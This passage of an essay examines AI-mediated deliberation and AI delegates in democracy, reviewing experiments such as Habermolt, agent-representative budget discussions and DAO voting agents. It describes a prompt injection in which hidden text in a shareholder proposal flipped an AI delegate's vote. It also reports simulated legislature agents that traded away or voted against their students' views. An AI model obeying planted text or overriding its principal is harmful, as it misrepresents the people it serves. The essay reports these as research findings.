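where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure and $d$ measures how complex people's preferences are. If opinions vary along three dimensions, $d$ is 4. For five statements and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the expression comes to about 12,000, which still has to be multiplied by a constant. That is encouraging for a country, but unless the constant is small it is more opinions than GPT-4o, the model in their experiment, could read at once.

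The model's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and it put 86.7% of pairs of unequal ratings in the right order. It was bad at working out which people could agree on a statement, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to group people and had the model write statements for the groups.

In August 2024, the researchers asked 100 Americans to write about abortion and generated a proportional slate of five statements from the answers. As a baseline, they gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements. Another 100 people rated all ten statements. For each slate, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. On the proportional slate, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 on the baseline slate. The mean ratings were 5.31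 out of 6 for the proportional slate and 5.15 for the baseline.

So most of the success came from having five varied statements and matching people to them afterwards, which even a simple prompt achieved. The method's own advantage is clearer in the search for neglected groups. The largest group that could object to the proportional slate by pointing to a baseline statement had five members, while the largest that could object to the baseline slate by pointing to a proportional one had nine. A violation needs 20, so neither slate failed, but this check covered only ten statements and the guarantee covers all of them. Gelauff describes a randomised trial by Venkat that gives some outside support for using social choice. In it, people in a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm than by the one from Polis.

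### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argued that democratic processes struggle to achieve three things at once: wide participation, careful deliberation and equality between participants. Elections include everyone and count votes equally, but voters needn't deliberate. Online forums let anyone join the discussion, but organised interests can dominate them. Citizens' assemblies combine equality with careful deliberation, but only for a small number of people. Achieving all three can be very slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite the redesign of the American system for allocating donated kidneys, which won wide praise after a public consultation that took 20 years.

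They think AI mediation could make the conflict less severe. On participation, a human can't combine a thousand written opinions, but the amount of text that leading models can read at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. However, a statement designed to win endorsement from a thousand people may be short and bland. Low and colleagues compared ten aggregation methods and found a similar trade-off between how representative a statement was and how actionable it was. It is also hard to check whether a statement reflects a thousand real opinions or includes some the model invented.

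The most concrete suggestion from Tessler, Evans and colleagues is to work in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally combine the ten results. An advantage is that people could inspect each layer. But the seating would matter a lot. If 100 residents share an unusual concern and one sits at each table, they are outnumbered nine to one and their concern may never reach the second layer. If they filled ten tables instead, a tenth of the statements reaching that layer would come from their tables. The researchers present the layered design as something to test and report no trial of it.

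Equality depends on the reward model, because it effectively fills in the ballots for the simulated election. If it predicts people's views less accurately when they write in non-standard English, their votes will represent them less well. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing participants its predictions so that they can correct them. The current system does little for the quality of deliberation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that it gives participants no information and relies on them already knowing the subject. An AI adviser could supply facts or help people put their views into words, but it could also steer them. Participants also never hear one another's voices, which could make it much harder to build trust between people who disagree, though it may not matter for drafting a text.

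### What a summary leaves out

A legislator can't read ten thousand opinions in an afternoon, so someone has to shorten them. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues that this is never neutral, because it determines what an institution learns and what gets lost. It is a form of power even when nobody lies. If 900 people mention cost, 80 mention hospitals and 20 describe a danger that only they have noticed, a one-page summary can omit the 20 and still be accurate in every sentence.

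Noveck wants AI-assisted listening to meet five standards: fidelity to what people said, plurality, traceability, contestability and a clear connection to decisions. Polis does best on fidelity because it keeps people's own words, in comments of up to 140 characters. The Habermas Machine rewrites people's words, but the same people then say whether they accept the result. In the abortion experiment, GPT-4o first condensed each person's answers into bullet points. Only strangers rated the final statements, and the people who had written the answers never saw them.

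Generative social choice was designed to represent a plurality of views and does this best of the three methods, but a slate of five statements does not guarantee representation for a view that 15% of people hold. Polis shows disagreement but caps the number of groups at five. The Habermas Machine produces a single statement that can mention dissent, but how prominently it does so depends on the drafting.

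According to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary, people should also be able to trace outcomes back to the deliberation. Polis releases its votes but not enough data to reconstruct its groups. If the Habermas Machine kept every opinion, draft and predicted ranking, an auditor could rerun the count but could not easily explain why a model produced a particular phrase. The matching in generative social choice could also be used to show Ruth which statement is supposed to represent her, so that she could dispute it.

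The Habermas Machine is the easiest to contest because its procedure includes critiques. A Polis participant can vote against a statement but can't appeal if a moderator rejects one of her own. Fish and colleagues propose a good check for high-stakes uses of their method. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the generated slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements revealed a neglected group. This would protect such a group even if the model made serious mistakes, provided that one of its members had written a statement the others supported.

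None of the three methods connects its result to a decision, so the government using the method decides what to do with the result. Noveck warns that consultation without action produces cynicism. Public bodies have used Polis or its offshoots in Finland, the Netherlands, Britain, the United States and Taiwan, where Polis was part of a consultation on regulating Uber. In Austria, five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 participants contributed to a national climate assembly in 2022. Anthis and colleagues mention a newer platform, Deliberation.io, which the Office of the Chief Technology Officer in Washington, D.C., used in 2025 to facilitate public discussion.

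Some of these exercises are much smaller than the technology allows. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a consultation on AI regulation by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project that combines online voting with meetings. By 17 December 2024, 104 people in a country of 23 million had voted on Polis, and three days later 44 volunteers attended a workshop in Taipei. The Polis report identified five opinion groups, an average of about 21 voters per group.

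## Two tests of agents that deliberate for people

Participating in a consultation like vTaiwan's takes time, because people have to read what others wrote, respond, and return as the discussion moves on. An AI mediator lets an organiser handle more contributions but saves the contributors very little work. In AI-delegated deliberation, agents take part in people's place. Low and colleagues tried this on a public website called Habermolt, and Anthis and colleagues tried it in controlled experiments, with thousands of simulated groups and then with 746 real people.

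### Habermolt

A new user starts by chatting with an agent, which asks one question at a time and saves what it learns in a memory file. The agent then checks the open discussions on a schedule the user sets. When it joins one, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences on the user's behalf. If it judges that an important position is missing, it can also propose a statement for the whole group to adopt. Each agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner. Users who care about a topic can send their agent to a particular discussion, and the agent interviews them about the topic first. They can also connect an agent they run themselves.

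Discussions have no rounds and stay open until their creator closes them. When a new statement arrives, the platform inserts it in the middle of the ranking of each agent that has already voted. Agents can move it the next time they look. Until they do, the new statement loses to any statement that most agents had put in their top half. Each agent had only one ranking on record for each discussion, which suggests that few of them reconsidered.

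By May 2026 the site had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. That is about 15 opinions per agent, probably more than most of these users would have written themselves. But the opinions were rather alike. Low and colleagues measured this by cosine similarity, which compares two texts as lists of numbers and equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Opinions that agents wrote from memory, without consulting their users, had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is".

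Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 that agents wrote on their own. The interviewed users had also picked their discussions, so they may have had more distinctive views or picked more divisive topics. Still, agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the sameness probably isn't specific to one model.

Giving agents more to remember didn't help either. Agents with longer memories wrote slightly more typical opinions (the correlation between memory length and similarity to the other agents' opinions was +0.15). This fits the earlier finding by Peng and colleagues that hours of survey answers barely improved a digital twin's accuracy. An interview on the specific topic looks more promising than a longer general file, but it takes up the time that delegation was supposed to save.

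An interview also lets the agent influence its user. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys give the example of a discussion about banning social media for people under 15. A parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but the same parent leans against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

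### Consensus without much content

The statements that won on Habermolt tended to be bland. Low and colleagues had AI judges rate how actionable statements were on a scale from 1, a pure principle, to 5, a drafted policy. "Developers should act responsibly" would get a 1. "Developers must wait 90 days before using a new model in research" would get about a 4, because it names who must do what and by when. A small GPT model gave the winning statements an average of 2.2, and a small Claude model gave them 1.5. The agents had instructions to propose specific statements and rank vague ones low.

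Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's process with nine alternatives on ten of the site's discussions. The most actionable statements came from a single model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific. They scored 3.9 with the GPT judge and 2.9 with the Claude judge. To measure representativeness, each judge read an agent's profile and opinion, then chose between a method's statement and a baseline statement written by a single model with a more general prompt. A method's score is the share of these comparisons it won, so 0.50 means it did no better than the baseline.

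Habermolt's process scored highest for representativeness with both judges, at 0.62 with the GPT judge and 0.93 with the Claude judge. The model instructed to be specific scored 0.26 and 0.87, which was far below the baseline with the GPT judge but far above it with the Claude judge. Switching from Habermolt's process to this model would nearly double actionability, from 1.5 to 2.9, but would lower representativeness by 6 points according to the Claude judge and 36 according to the GPT judge. Low and colleagues conclude that designers have to trade one quality against the other, but they didn't ask users which statement they preferred, and the judges' scores leave the size of the trade-off almost completely open.

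### Corrections that users rarely made

Users can edit anything their agent writes, and the platform immediately recalculates the result. Of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have read their agents' opinions and agreed with them, but Low and Duys suspect that people don't check when the outcome won't change anything. They found that getting people to come back was at least as hard as representing them, even with a weekly email about the riskiest thing their agent had done.

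A few users explained what was wrong, about half of them after an email asked them to check a doubtful opinion. Some toned their agents down, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting" in a description of AI as infrastructure. Others added a consideration the agent had left out or asked for plainer language, and one wrote, "I don't even know what this is saying."

The platform's instructions may explain many of these complaints. Low and colleagues had told the agents to open with a clear claim, avoid words like "however", and never present both sides. They wanted to prevent empty, balanced summaries. But some users seem to have been putting back doubts that their agents had been told to leave out. Every agent that Habermolt hosts gets the same instructions, so this problem could affect everyone who uses one.

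When a user does correct an agent, the correction usually updates its memory and so affects later opinions. It doesn't change opinions the agent has already given in other discussions, which the user would have to find and fix one by one. The more active the agent has been, the longer this takes. The platform also doesn't record whether the agent misunderstood the user or the user changed their mind. If Ruth changed 60 days back to 90, an organiser counting misrepresentations would need to know which had happened.

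### What gives an agent influence

Habermolt couldn't show how much difference any one agent made, because nobody knows how a discussion would have ended without it. Anthis and colleagues tested this by randomly giving agents different instructions. They used 368 personas, simulated people whose life stories a language model had written from American demographic data. An agent interviewed each persona and then represented it in a group of five.

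In an initial experiment, 1,000 groups of agents representing personas wrote rules for swarms, which are large numbers of AI agents that coordinate with little human direction. The representatives agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest round allowed. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action. Personas found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but also in another group's policy 69% of the time. Most personas would therefore have got their favourite rule without a representative.

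The personas and the agents were all language models, so this agreement may be weak evidence of what people want. Anthis and colleagues cite work by Taubenfeld and others in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards their model's leanings during a debate. They also cite Ashery and others, who found that groups of agents can develop a collective bias that no individual agent has. Checking each agent separately before a discussion would not detect either effect.

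To create real disagreement, Anthis and colleagues had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. If a persona wants to give priority $i$ a share of $p_i$ percent and the group gives it $g_i$ percent, then

$$\text{similarity}=100-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{4}|p_i-g_i|$$

Suppose a persona wants to split a privacy budget 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four priorities, and the group settles on 25% for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so 20% of the money would have to move to turn one budget into the other. Subtracting 20 from 100 gives a similarity score of 80.

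The main experiment had 5,947 discussions, after Anthis and colleagues dropped 53 in which models refused to discuss biological research. Personas ended up closer to the group's budget if their agents wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific percentages or spoke later in each round. It made no significant difference whether an agent argued with stepwise logic or with personal stories and emotion. The experiment varied the style of argument but not its quality, so it didn't test whether the better argument wins, as people who favour deliberation hope.

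An agent's influence also depended on its underlying model. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 didn't differ significantly from one another. Two people with identical views could therefore get different results depending on which model they can afford or which one came with their phone.

Anthis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,000 discussions using only Google's Gemini models. This run gives better estimates of the size of each effect. The figures for length and cooperativeness assume that the measured trend holds across the whole range.

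| Change in the agent | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Messages of about 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Cooperativeness of 1 out of 10 instead of 10 | 3.1 |
| Asking for the persona's exact percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.5 |
| Asking for exaggerated percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.1 |
| Speaking fifth in each round instead of first | 1.8 |
| The most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

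These effects are substantial compared with the benefit of being represented at all. A persona's preferred budget scored 75.0 points for similarity to its own group's result and 68.8 for similarity to the results of groups it had no part in, a difference of 6.2 points. Writing long messages instead of very short ones added more than half that much. If the effects of length, cooperativeness and exact numbers are additive, a persona whose agent was wordy and stubborn and gave figures would gain about 9 points over one whose agent was terse and accommodating and gave none.

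Exaggeration was less of a problem than it can be when a rule averages everyone's numbers. If a persona wanted 60% for a priority and the draft gave it 40%, its agent was told to ask for 100%. Exaggerating worked worse than giving honest numbers in the main experiment and no better in the Gemini one. The drafting agent that wrote the final budget read the arguments and may have discounted extreme demands.

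That drafting agent had considerable power. Its instructions required it to move at least one priority by ten percentage points in most revisions, unless the group clearly favoured the current draft. Such a shift can change a persona's similarity by up to ten points, more than the average gain from having a representative.

### The experiment with 746 people

Anthis and colleagues then recruited Americans through an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Of the 814 people who finished, they excluded 68 who failed an attention check. Each remaining participant went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic in AI policy. In direct discussion, the participant debated a budget with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In discussion through a representative, an agent asked the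 participant an opening question and two follow-ups, then joined the discussion in their place. In the third process, a single AI model interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone.

Participants rated direct discussion 7.6, representation by an agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. Anthis and colleagues report in their abstract that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The satisfaction percentage depends on which of their measures one uses. The table gives each process's advantage over the single AI in standard deviations.

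| Measure | Agent | Direct discussion | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of all three processes at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |

The fairness figure differs from the published 82% because the effect sizes here are rounded. The 68% is correct for the questionnaire, but it is the most favourable of the three satisfaction results. The final comparison gives 58% and is arguably more informative, because participants had tried all the processes by then. Agents ranked above the single AI and below direct discussion on all three satisfaction measures, but did not differ significantly from direct discussion on fairness.

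The "direct discussion" was with AI agents, so the study can't show how representation by an agent compares with a meeting of people. Anthis and colleagues asked participants whether they would prefer a representative or a discussion with other humans, and they split evenly, but they were only imagining the discussion. Some found it hard to keep up with the AI agents, which might not have happened with human opponents. The budgets also had no effect outside the study, so participants lost nothing if an agent argued badly for them.

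Anthis and colleagues also found that the satisfaction gap between agents and direct discussion hardly changed when they adjusted for how accurately participants thought their agents had represented them. People apparently missed speaking for themselves for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. One wrote that they "had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview".

People's own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after an agent had represented them. That suggests people can learn from a discussion in which an agent speaks for them. But these participants followed the discussion, and someone who delegates to save time probably won't. The study also had no group that simply answered the same question twice, so some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency.

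Participants with less cooperative agents were more likely than average to prefer representation over direct discussion. Stubbornness therefore made agents both more influential and more attractive to the people they represented. If everyone can choose their agent, many will choose a stubborn one. Those people would then lose most of their advantage over one another, and the group would find it harder to compromise. About 80% of participants were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate the process in ways like this.

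### Trials with students and shareholders

Stanford political scientist Andy Hall ran a smaller trial with about thirty students, which he and two colleagues describe in Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*. The students voted on ten real shareholder proposals, and a week later each trained an agent on their values. The agents matched their votes 62% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Even if the errors were independent and equally common among supporters and opponents, agents this inaccurate would record 70% support for a proposal as about 55%.

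Two agents got all ten votes right. If every agent had a 62% chance on each vote, at least two of the thirty would get perfect scores only about 3% of the time, so some agents were probably better than others. One of the two students had asked for questions that would be especially hard for her, and the other had told his agent to argue with him. These methods are worth testing again, but two successes in one class can't show that they work.

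Hall's team then put the agents into a simulated legislature to vote on the three most divisive proposals. Each agent had 100 tokens and could buy or sell votes, and the students could watch but not intervene. One agent sold its vote on the issue its student cared about least and spent the proceeds on the other two. Another voted against its student's views on every issue and gave no clear reason, and a third changed sides on the proposal that mattered most to its student. Many agents paid other agents to vote the way those agents were already going to.

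The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the tokens were worth nothing, so better agents bargaining over something of real value might do so more sensibly. The students had also taught their agents mostly what they wanted and little about what they would give up for it. Ruth would need to teach her agent whether she cares more about the 90 days or the independent testing before it could trade one for the other.

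In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall describes a delegate he built to advise him on shareholder votes. It correctly recommended a no vote on a proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks. He then added text to the proposal that people couldn't see but the model could, falsely claiming that large investors supported it, and the delegate recommended a yes vote. He needed about ten minutes to find a way to change its recommendation. The consequences would be much worse in an election, where everyone's agent reads the same proposal. If millions of agents ran on the same model, one well-chosen passage could change a large share of their votes at once.

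### AI delegates in online organisations

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, are online groups that run partly on software and often manage shared money. Members usually vote in proportion to the tokens they own. DAOs are convenient for testing AI delegates because their proposals and votes are already digital.

The largest of these tests, *DAO-AI* (2025), covers 3,383 past proposals from eight large DAOs. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of the field, describes strong agreement between the AI votes and the real outcomes. According to the survey, language models can already approximate the median voter. That may help an organisation predict its own decisions, but it doesn't show that an agent can represent a member who disagrees with the median. If token holdings determine the outcomes, an agent that matches those outcomes is also matching the preferences of the largest holders.

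Some delegates have cast real votes. Blockful's *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance* describes agents that vote in DAOs according to a declared bias, the organisation's constitution and the text of the proposal. One is biased towards spending on public goods in ENS, which runs a naming system for the Ethereum blockchain. Members can pick a delegate whose bias they like or write instructions for a new one. When many members share a ready-made delegate, it works more like a political party than a personal agent. Its bias is public, but Blockful runs the agents on its own servers.

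Ailve DAO, described in *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), goes further: one AI agent handles every proposal, including the voting, and can pay out funds automatically. Members who trust such an agent too much may stop noticing when circumstances change, and outsiders may learn to game it. It could also concentrate influence if its designers set voting weights without member oversight. NEAR House of Stake's *Stanford OpenLab Research Partnership* announces a plan to build and study agents in a working DAO, which could provide the evidence from real decisions that the laboratory studies lack.

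Evidence on human delegates suggests that delegation won't solve low engagement. Some online organisations use liquid democracy, which lets members lend their votes to another member. Hall's *Liquid democracy in the wild* reports joint work with Sho Miyazaki in which more delegation led to more voting overall, especially when members could easily inform themselves, but low participation remained the most basic obstacle. People who never choose a human delegate may not train an AI one either.

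Japan's Team Mirai, a political party founded in 2025, uses AI more narrowly. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, a chatbot asks citizens about a problem and drafts a proposal, which the party's lawmakers may submit to the national legislature if enough citizens back it. The party won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026. Its bills are mostly small and uncontroversial, but people decide which ones to support, and the party's lawmakers can vote in the legislature.

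### Proposed repairs

Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a speaking budget, such as ten messages to use at any time, so that no agent can dominate by speaking more often. In their experiments, however, agents gained influence through longer messages, so the budget would have to be set in words. Letting agents choose when to speak could also increase the advantage of speaking late, because they would all want to save their messages for the end. Rotating the speaking order would be simpler.

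Organisers could also make every agent equally cooperative, but some people have good reason to be stubborn. A resident whose house is about to be demolished shouldn't have to use an agent as accommodating as everyone else's. Running every agent on the same model would remove differences in influence between models, but people would have to give up control of their own agents, and everyone would be exposed to the same bias.

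For large populations, Anthis and colleagues propose committees whose proposals go to other committees for discussion and revision. With groups of five, a million people would need nine layers to reach a single result. A mistake or a drafting habit in an early layer could carry through all the later ones, and the views of a thinly spread minority could be lost in the first, as in the layered design for the Habermas Machine. Nobody has yet tested speaking budgets or committees with these agents.

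Low and colleagues emphasize memory more. They want to replace the single block of text with separate entries that a user can edit, each linked to the opinions it influenced. Ruth's file might then have one entry for the 90 days, one for her hospital's need to patch its computers and one for independent testing. If she corrected the last entry, the platform could find every discussion in which her agent had relied on it. Low and colleagues also suggest asking users who make a change whether the agent was wrong or they have changed their minds.

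These changes would make each correction more useful, but someone still has to notice the mistake first. Low and colleagues suggest more frequent reminders and questions that appear while people are using the site. Low and Duys expect people to pay more attention when a deliberation has real consequences. Until then, an organiser could interview a random sample of users about a topic and compare their answers with what their agents had written. This would measure how often agents misrepresent people without relying on the few who come back to complain.

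## Whether being represented by an agent counts as taking part

Suppose those interviews showed that agents almost never misrepresented anyone. Ruth's agent would have argued for 90 days just as she would have, but she would have been at work the whole time. It isn't obvious that she took part in the decision. Low and colleagues point out that all political representation has this problem. Representation lets large groups make decisions, but a few people end up deciding for the rest.

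An agent could play four roles for a citizen. It could inform her by finding a bill on waiting periods and summarising the arguments. It could advise her by recommending a vote. It could negotiate by offering and accepting compromises. Or it could vote on her behalf, and its choice would count even if she never looked at the bill.

### The case for political proxies

Schneier and Sanders (2025) begin *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, an extract from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, with the premise that voters can tell the people they elect very little. A few big issues decide an election, and the winner works out the rest. Ballot measures are more specific, but voters can only say yes or no, so a popular idea can fail because of its wording and not return to the ballot for years. Few people have time to study even these measures.

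When a vote bundles several issues, the majority can also lose on every one of them. Suppose five people choose between a Blue party and a Green party that disagree on three issues. Three of them agree with Blue on two issues and with Green on the third, which is different for each of them. The other two agree with Green on everything. Blue wins 3 to 2, although Green's position has a 3 to 2 majority on each issue. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Agents voting issue by issue would avoid it, but they might also approve every spending proposal and every tax cut, whereas a party has to defend its budget as a whole.

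Proxies might also help people the present system leaves out. Schneier and Sanders mention poorer citizens, who often vote less, and minorities that lose in every district. Lavi presents the one-bot-per-citizen model as a way to increase human agency, because people who delegate civic duties can take part in more decisions. Anthis and colleagues add that agents could discuss information that companies and governments can't readily share with the public. For example, a developer might let Ruth's agent read a security report that it would never show her.

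The comparison with politicians also helps the case for agents. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), a mostly critical paper, accepts that politicians often represent voters badly and that a well-made agent could follow its principal's preferences more faithfully. It calls the experiment worth running, although it concludes that AI representatives seem a bad idea on first principles.

However, an argument for personal agents based only on better results could also justify replacing democracy. *The Perfect Politician* (2023) warns that leading theories suggest democracy might become obsolete if AI could secure better political outcomes. A single well-informed AI ruler could then replace the millions of agents. Anyone who prefers one agent per citizen must think that participation matters for reasons other than its results, and must show that people represented by agents still participate.

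### Changing one's mind

Deliberation is meant to change people as well as record their opinions. Someone who hears an opponent's reasons may revise her own view, or at least understand why she lost, but only if she follows the exchange. Since Ruth is at the hospital, the discussion can change her agent's position without changing her mind, so it lacks part of what makes deliberation valuable.

*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* separates two objections to counting representation by an agent as taking part. The first is that agents may treat a person's answers in an early interview as fixed, which designers could correct by letting people update them. The second is that people gain something from meeting those they disagree with and adjusting their views as a result, which a better interview can't provide.

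Agents that report back are a good reply to the complaint about fixed preferences. Before Ruth's agent accepts 60 days, it could bring her the best argument against 90 and ask what she thinks. People in the trial by Anthis and colleagues revised their budgets after an agent spoke for them, though they were watching the discussion. But five rounds that agents could finish in minutes would take five days if every principal had a day to respond after each round. Reporting back would also be difficult in the confidential discussions that Anthis and colleagues envisage, because an agent that gave way after reading a secret report couldn't tell Ruth why.

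A defender of agents can also reply that voters are absent from parliament. If a decision is illegitimate whenever the people represented were absent and did not change their minds, most laws are already illegitimate. I think this defeats the objection as an argument against all delegation. But members of parliament meet their opponents, and they can explain to constituents why they changed their minds. If agents replaced them, there might be no people left in the debate to persuade. Agents are therefore easier to defend as an addition to a human assembly than as a replacement for one.

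### A judgement or a forecast

A law binds people who opposed it, and part of the justification is that they had an equal say in making it. Having a say means making a decision. A voter can change her decision until she casts her ballot, and she is responsible for it. A forecast of her decision is only information about her, and someone else can produce it without her doing anything. A count of forecasts therefore lacks the authority of a vote, even if every forecast is correct.

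Other institutions already make this distinction. Even a perfect opinion poll wouldn't replace an election, and a bank can't enforce a loan that a customer never signed by arguing that she would have signed it. In *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, ‘Who Does It Serve?’*, Reisman (2025) similarly holds that legitimacy comes from how people decide and that AI cannot confer it.

The best argument that being represented by an agent counts as taking part is that appointing the agent is itself a decision. Shareholders appoint proxies, and people give relatives power of attorney. If a voter chooses her agent, limits what it may vote on and can dismiss it, its votes get their authority from her appointment. How accurately the agent represents her views matters because it shows whether the agent is doing its job.

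This reply works only for agents that people have chosen. It doesn't cover a digital twin that a company builds from purchase records, or an agent that a government assigns to everyone who doesn't opt out. This weakens the promise to include absent people, because someone who never votes may never appoint an agent either. Schneier and Sanders also suggest proxies for children, animals and future generations. A future person can't appoint an agent, correct it or dismiss it, so the agent would follow whoever wrote its instructions. Such an agent might still be useful in a debate, much as a court-appointed lawyer can be for a child. Schneier and Sanders say this wouldn't amount to giving these groups the vote.

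People must also be able to use the right to withdraw before a vote is final. If Ruth learns on Friday how her agent voted on Thursday, she can dismiss the agent but can't undo the vote. A voting agent would have to announce its choice some days before the vote and let her overrule it. Her instructions can also become outdated. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review of projects that involve the public in designing AI, warns that a model that captures someone's preferences accurately when it is trained may become stale as those preferences change. The review also found that project teams often justified using stand-ins by citing limits on their own and participants' time and resources. An organiser who saves money by consulting agents has less reason to keep asking the people they represent.

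Agents compare less favourably with elected representatives on accountability. A legislator uses her own judgement on questions her voters never considered, but she can defend it in public and lose her seat over it. An agent can't take responsibility in this way, so Ruth would have to answer for votes she may never have seen.

*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* adds that people who lose to AI agents would have little reason to accept the result. This is persuasive when a language model decides which compromise best reflects everyone's views, because nobody can inspect how it reached its answer. It is less persuasive when each agent casts one vote and officials count them, since the counting rule is as simple as it is now. Losers might still doubt that the agents voted as instructed, but a public count would at least settle which side had more votes.

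### Losing the habit of judging

Schneier and Sanders worry that proxies could cause people's capacity for democracy to "atrophy". The argument assumes that political judgement is a skill people keep by using it, and that someone who delegates her votes will use it less. But she needs the same skill to supervise her agent, so the longer the delegation seems to go well, the less able she may be to notice the agent's mistakes. She might also start to believe the agent's account of her views and lose her own convictions.

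Schneier and Sanders argue that people should mind forgetting how to govern themselves, even if they don't mind forgetting how to drive once cars drive themselves. Schneier and Sanders don't measure whether people lose the skill of self-government, and the existing trials were too short to detect such a loss.

Whether delegating to an agent weakens people's political judgement probably depends on how much they followed politics before. Someone who reads bills and argues about them at work could lose much of that habit. People who have never followed a bill have no such habit to lose, and an agent that asks them two questions a month might help them form one. Agents would therefore do the most good if they attracted people who don't take part, but those already keen on politics may well sign up first.

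Not everyone else is indifferent, either. Anthis and colleagues cite research by Neblo and others which found that more people are willing to deliberate than is commonly assumed, and that dissatisfaction with ordinary politics is part of what attracts citizens to deliberation. Some of these people may want an easier way to take part themselves more than they want a proxy.

Designers could build some voting practice into the system. Each year, Ruth's agent might pick four of the forty bills at random, record how it would vote on them, and leave the votes to her. At an hour each, they would take her four hours. Comparing her four votes with the agent's would reveal little about her own agent, but a thousand people doing the same would produce 4,000 comparisons, which would help show whether agents were becoming less accurate. People would keep using some of their own judgement, but delegation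 would be less convenient, and those who signed up to save time might skip their four bills.

### Organised publics

The remaining objection is that democracy depends on groups, and giving each person an agent leaves them out. People form many of their political views in unions, churches, parties and workplaces, so some of their preferences may not exist yet when they are interviewed. Lasting groups also give people a reason to accept defeat, because members expect to bargain again and perhaps win next time. A system that interviews people separately and adds up the answers may measure opinion well, but it does nothing to build these groups and might draw people away from them. The philosopher John Dewey thought of a public in roughly this way, as people who recognise that a problem affects them and act together to deal with it.

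Adding up individuals' preferences can miss their ability to work together despite disagreement. One example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organising group in Minnesota whose members include Muslim centres, churches, childcare providers and rural working-class people. When the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022, the progressive Christians were furious, while the Muslim coalition and part of the rural membership supported the ruling. According to Doran Schrantz, then its executive director, the group held together because its leaders had spent years practising how to negotiate such differences. The next year, ISAIAH was a core part of the coalition behind a large package of social legislation, which passed with a one-vote majority in the state senate.

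An agent loyal only to one member might have advised her to leave the coalition in 2022, since it was stopping her from acting on something she cared about deeply. Staying made sense only if she valued what the group could do later and trusted the other members to stay too. An agent could learn that she did, but only if she had already built relationships with the other members.

The best reply is that agents could also help people organise. Ruth's agent could find other pharmacists whose hospitals need time to patch their computers, arrange a meeting and draft a joint letter. A small charity without paid staff could send an agent to hearings it now misses. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) suggests extending digital twins from citizens to organisations, and Anthis and colleagues say that agents could represent communities or viewpoints.

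Help with organising answers much of the objection because coordination takes more work than many groups can manage. But it replaces one bot per person with a mixture of personal and group agents, and the two kinds could disagree. Ruth's agent might argue for an immediate concession while the pharmacists' agent argues that everyone should hold out. An agent that models an organisation also can't replace the arguments among its members. It might accurately report last year's position when a meeting this week would have changed that position. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* makes the related point that new ideas often come from people active in public life. Agents that search for a compromise among existing opinions may never produce such ideas.

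### Which objections apply to which role

| Role | Changing one's mind | Judgement or forecast | Losing the habit | Organised publics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | No, it may help | No | Slightly, if she stops checking sources | Slightly, if it replaces talking to people |
| Advising | No, if it gives reasons | Only if she follows it automatically | Yes | Partly |
| Negotiating | Yes, unless it reports back | Yes, if its concessions bind her | Yes | Yes, unless it works through a group |
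| Voting | Yes, if she ignores the debate | Yes, unless she appoints it and can overrule it | Yes | Yes |

Of the roles an agent could play, informing citizens has the widest support. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* recommends that developers use language models to help citizens find, translate and understand information, and to improve informal political discussion. Even in this role, it matters who controls the agent, since a biased summary can affect how people vote even if they haven't delegated their vote.

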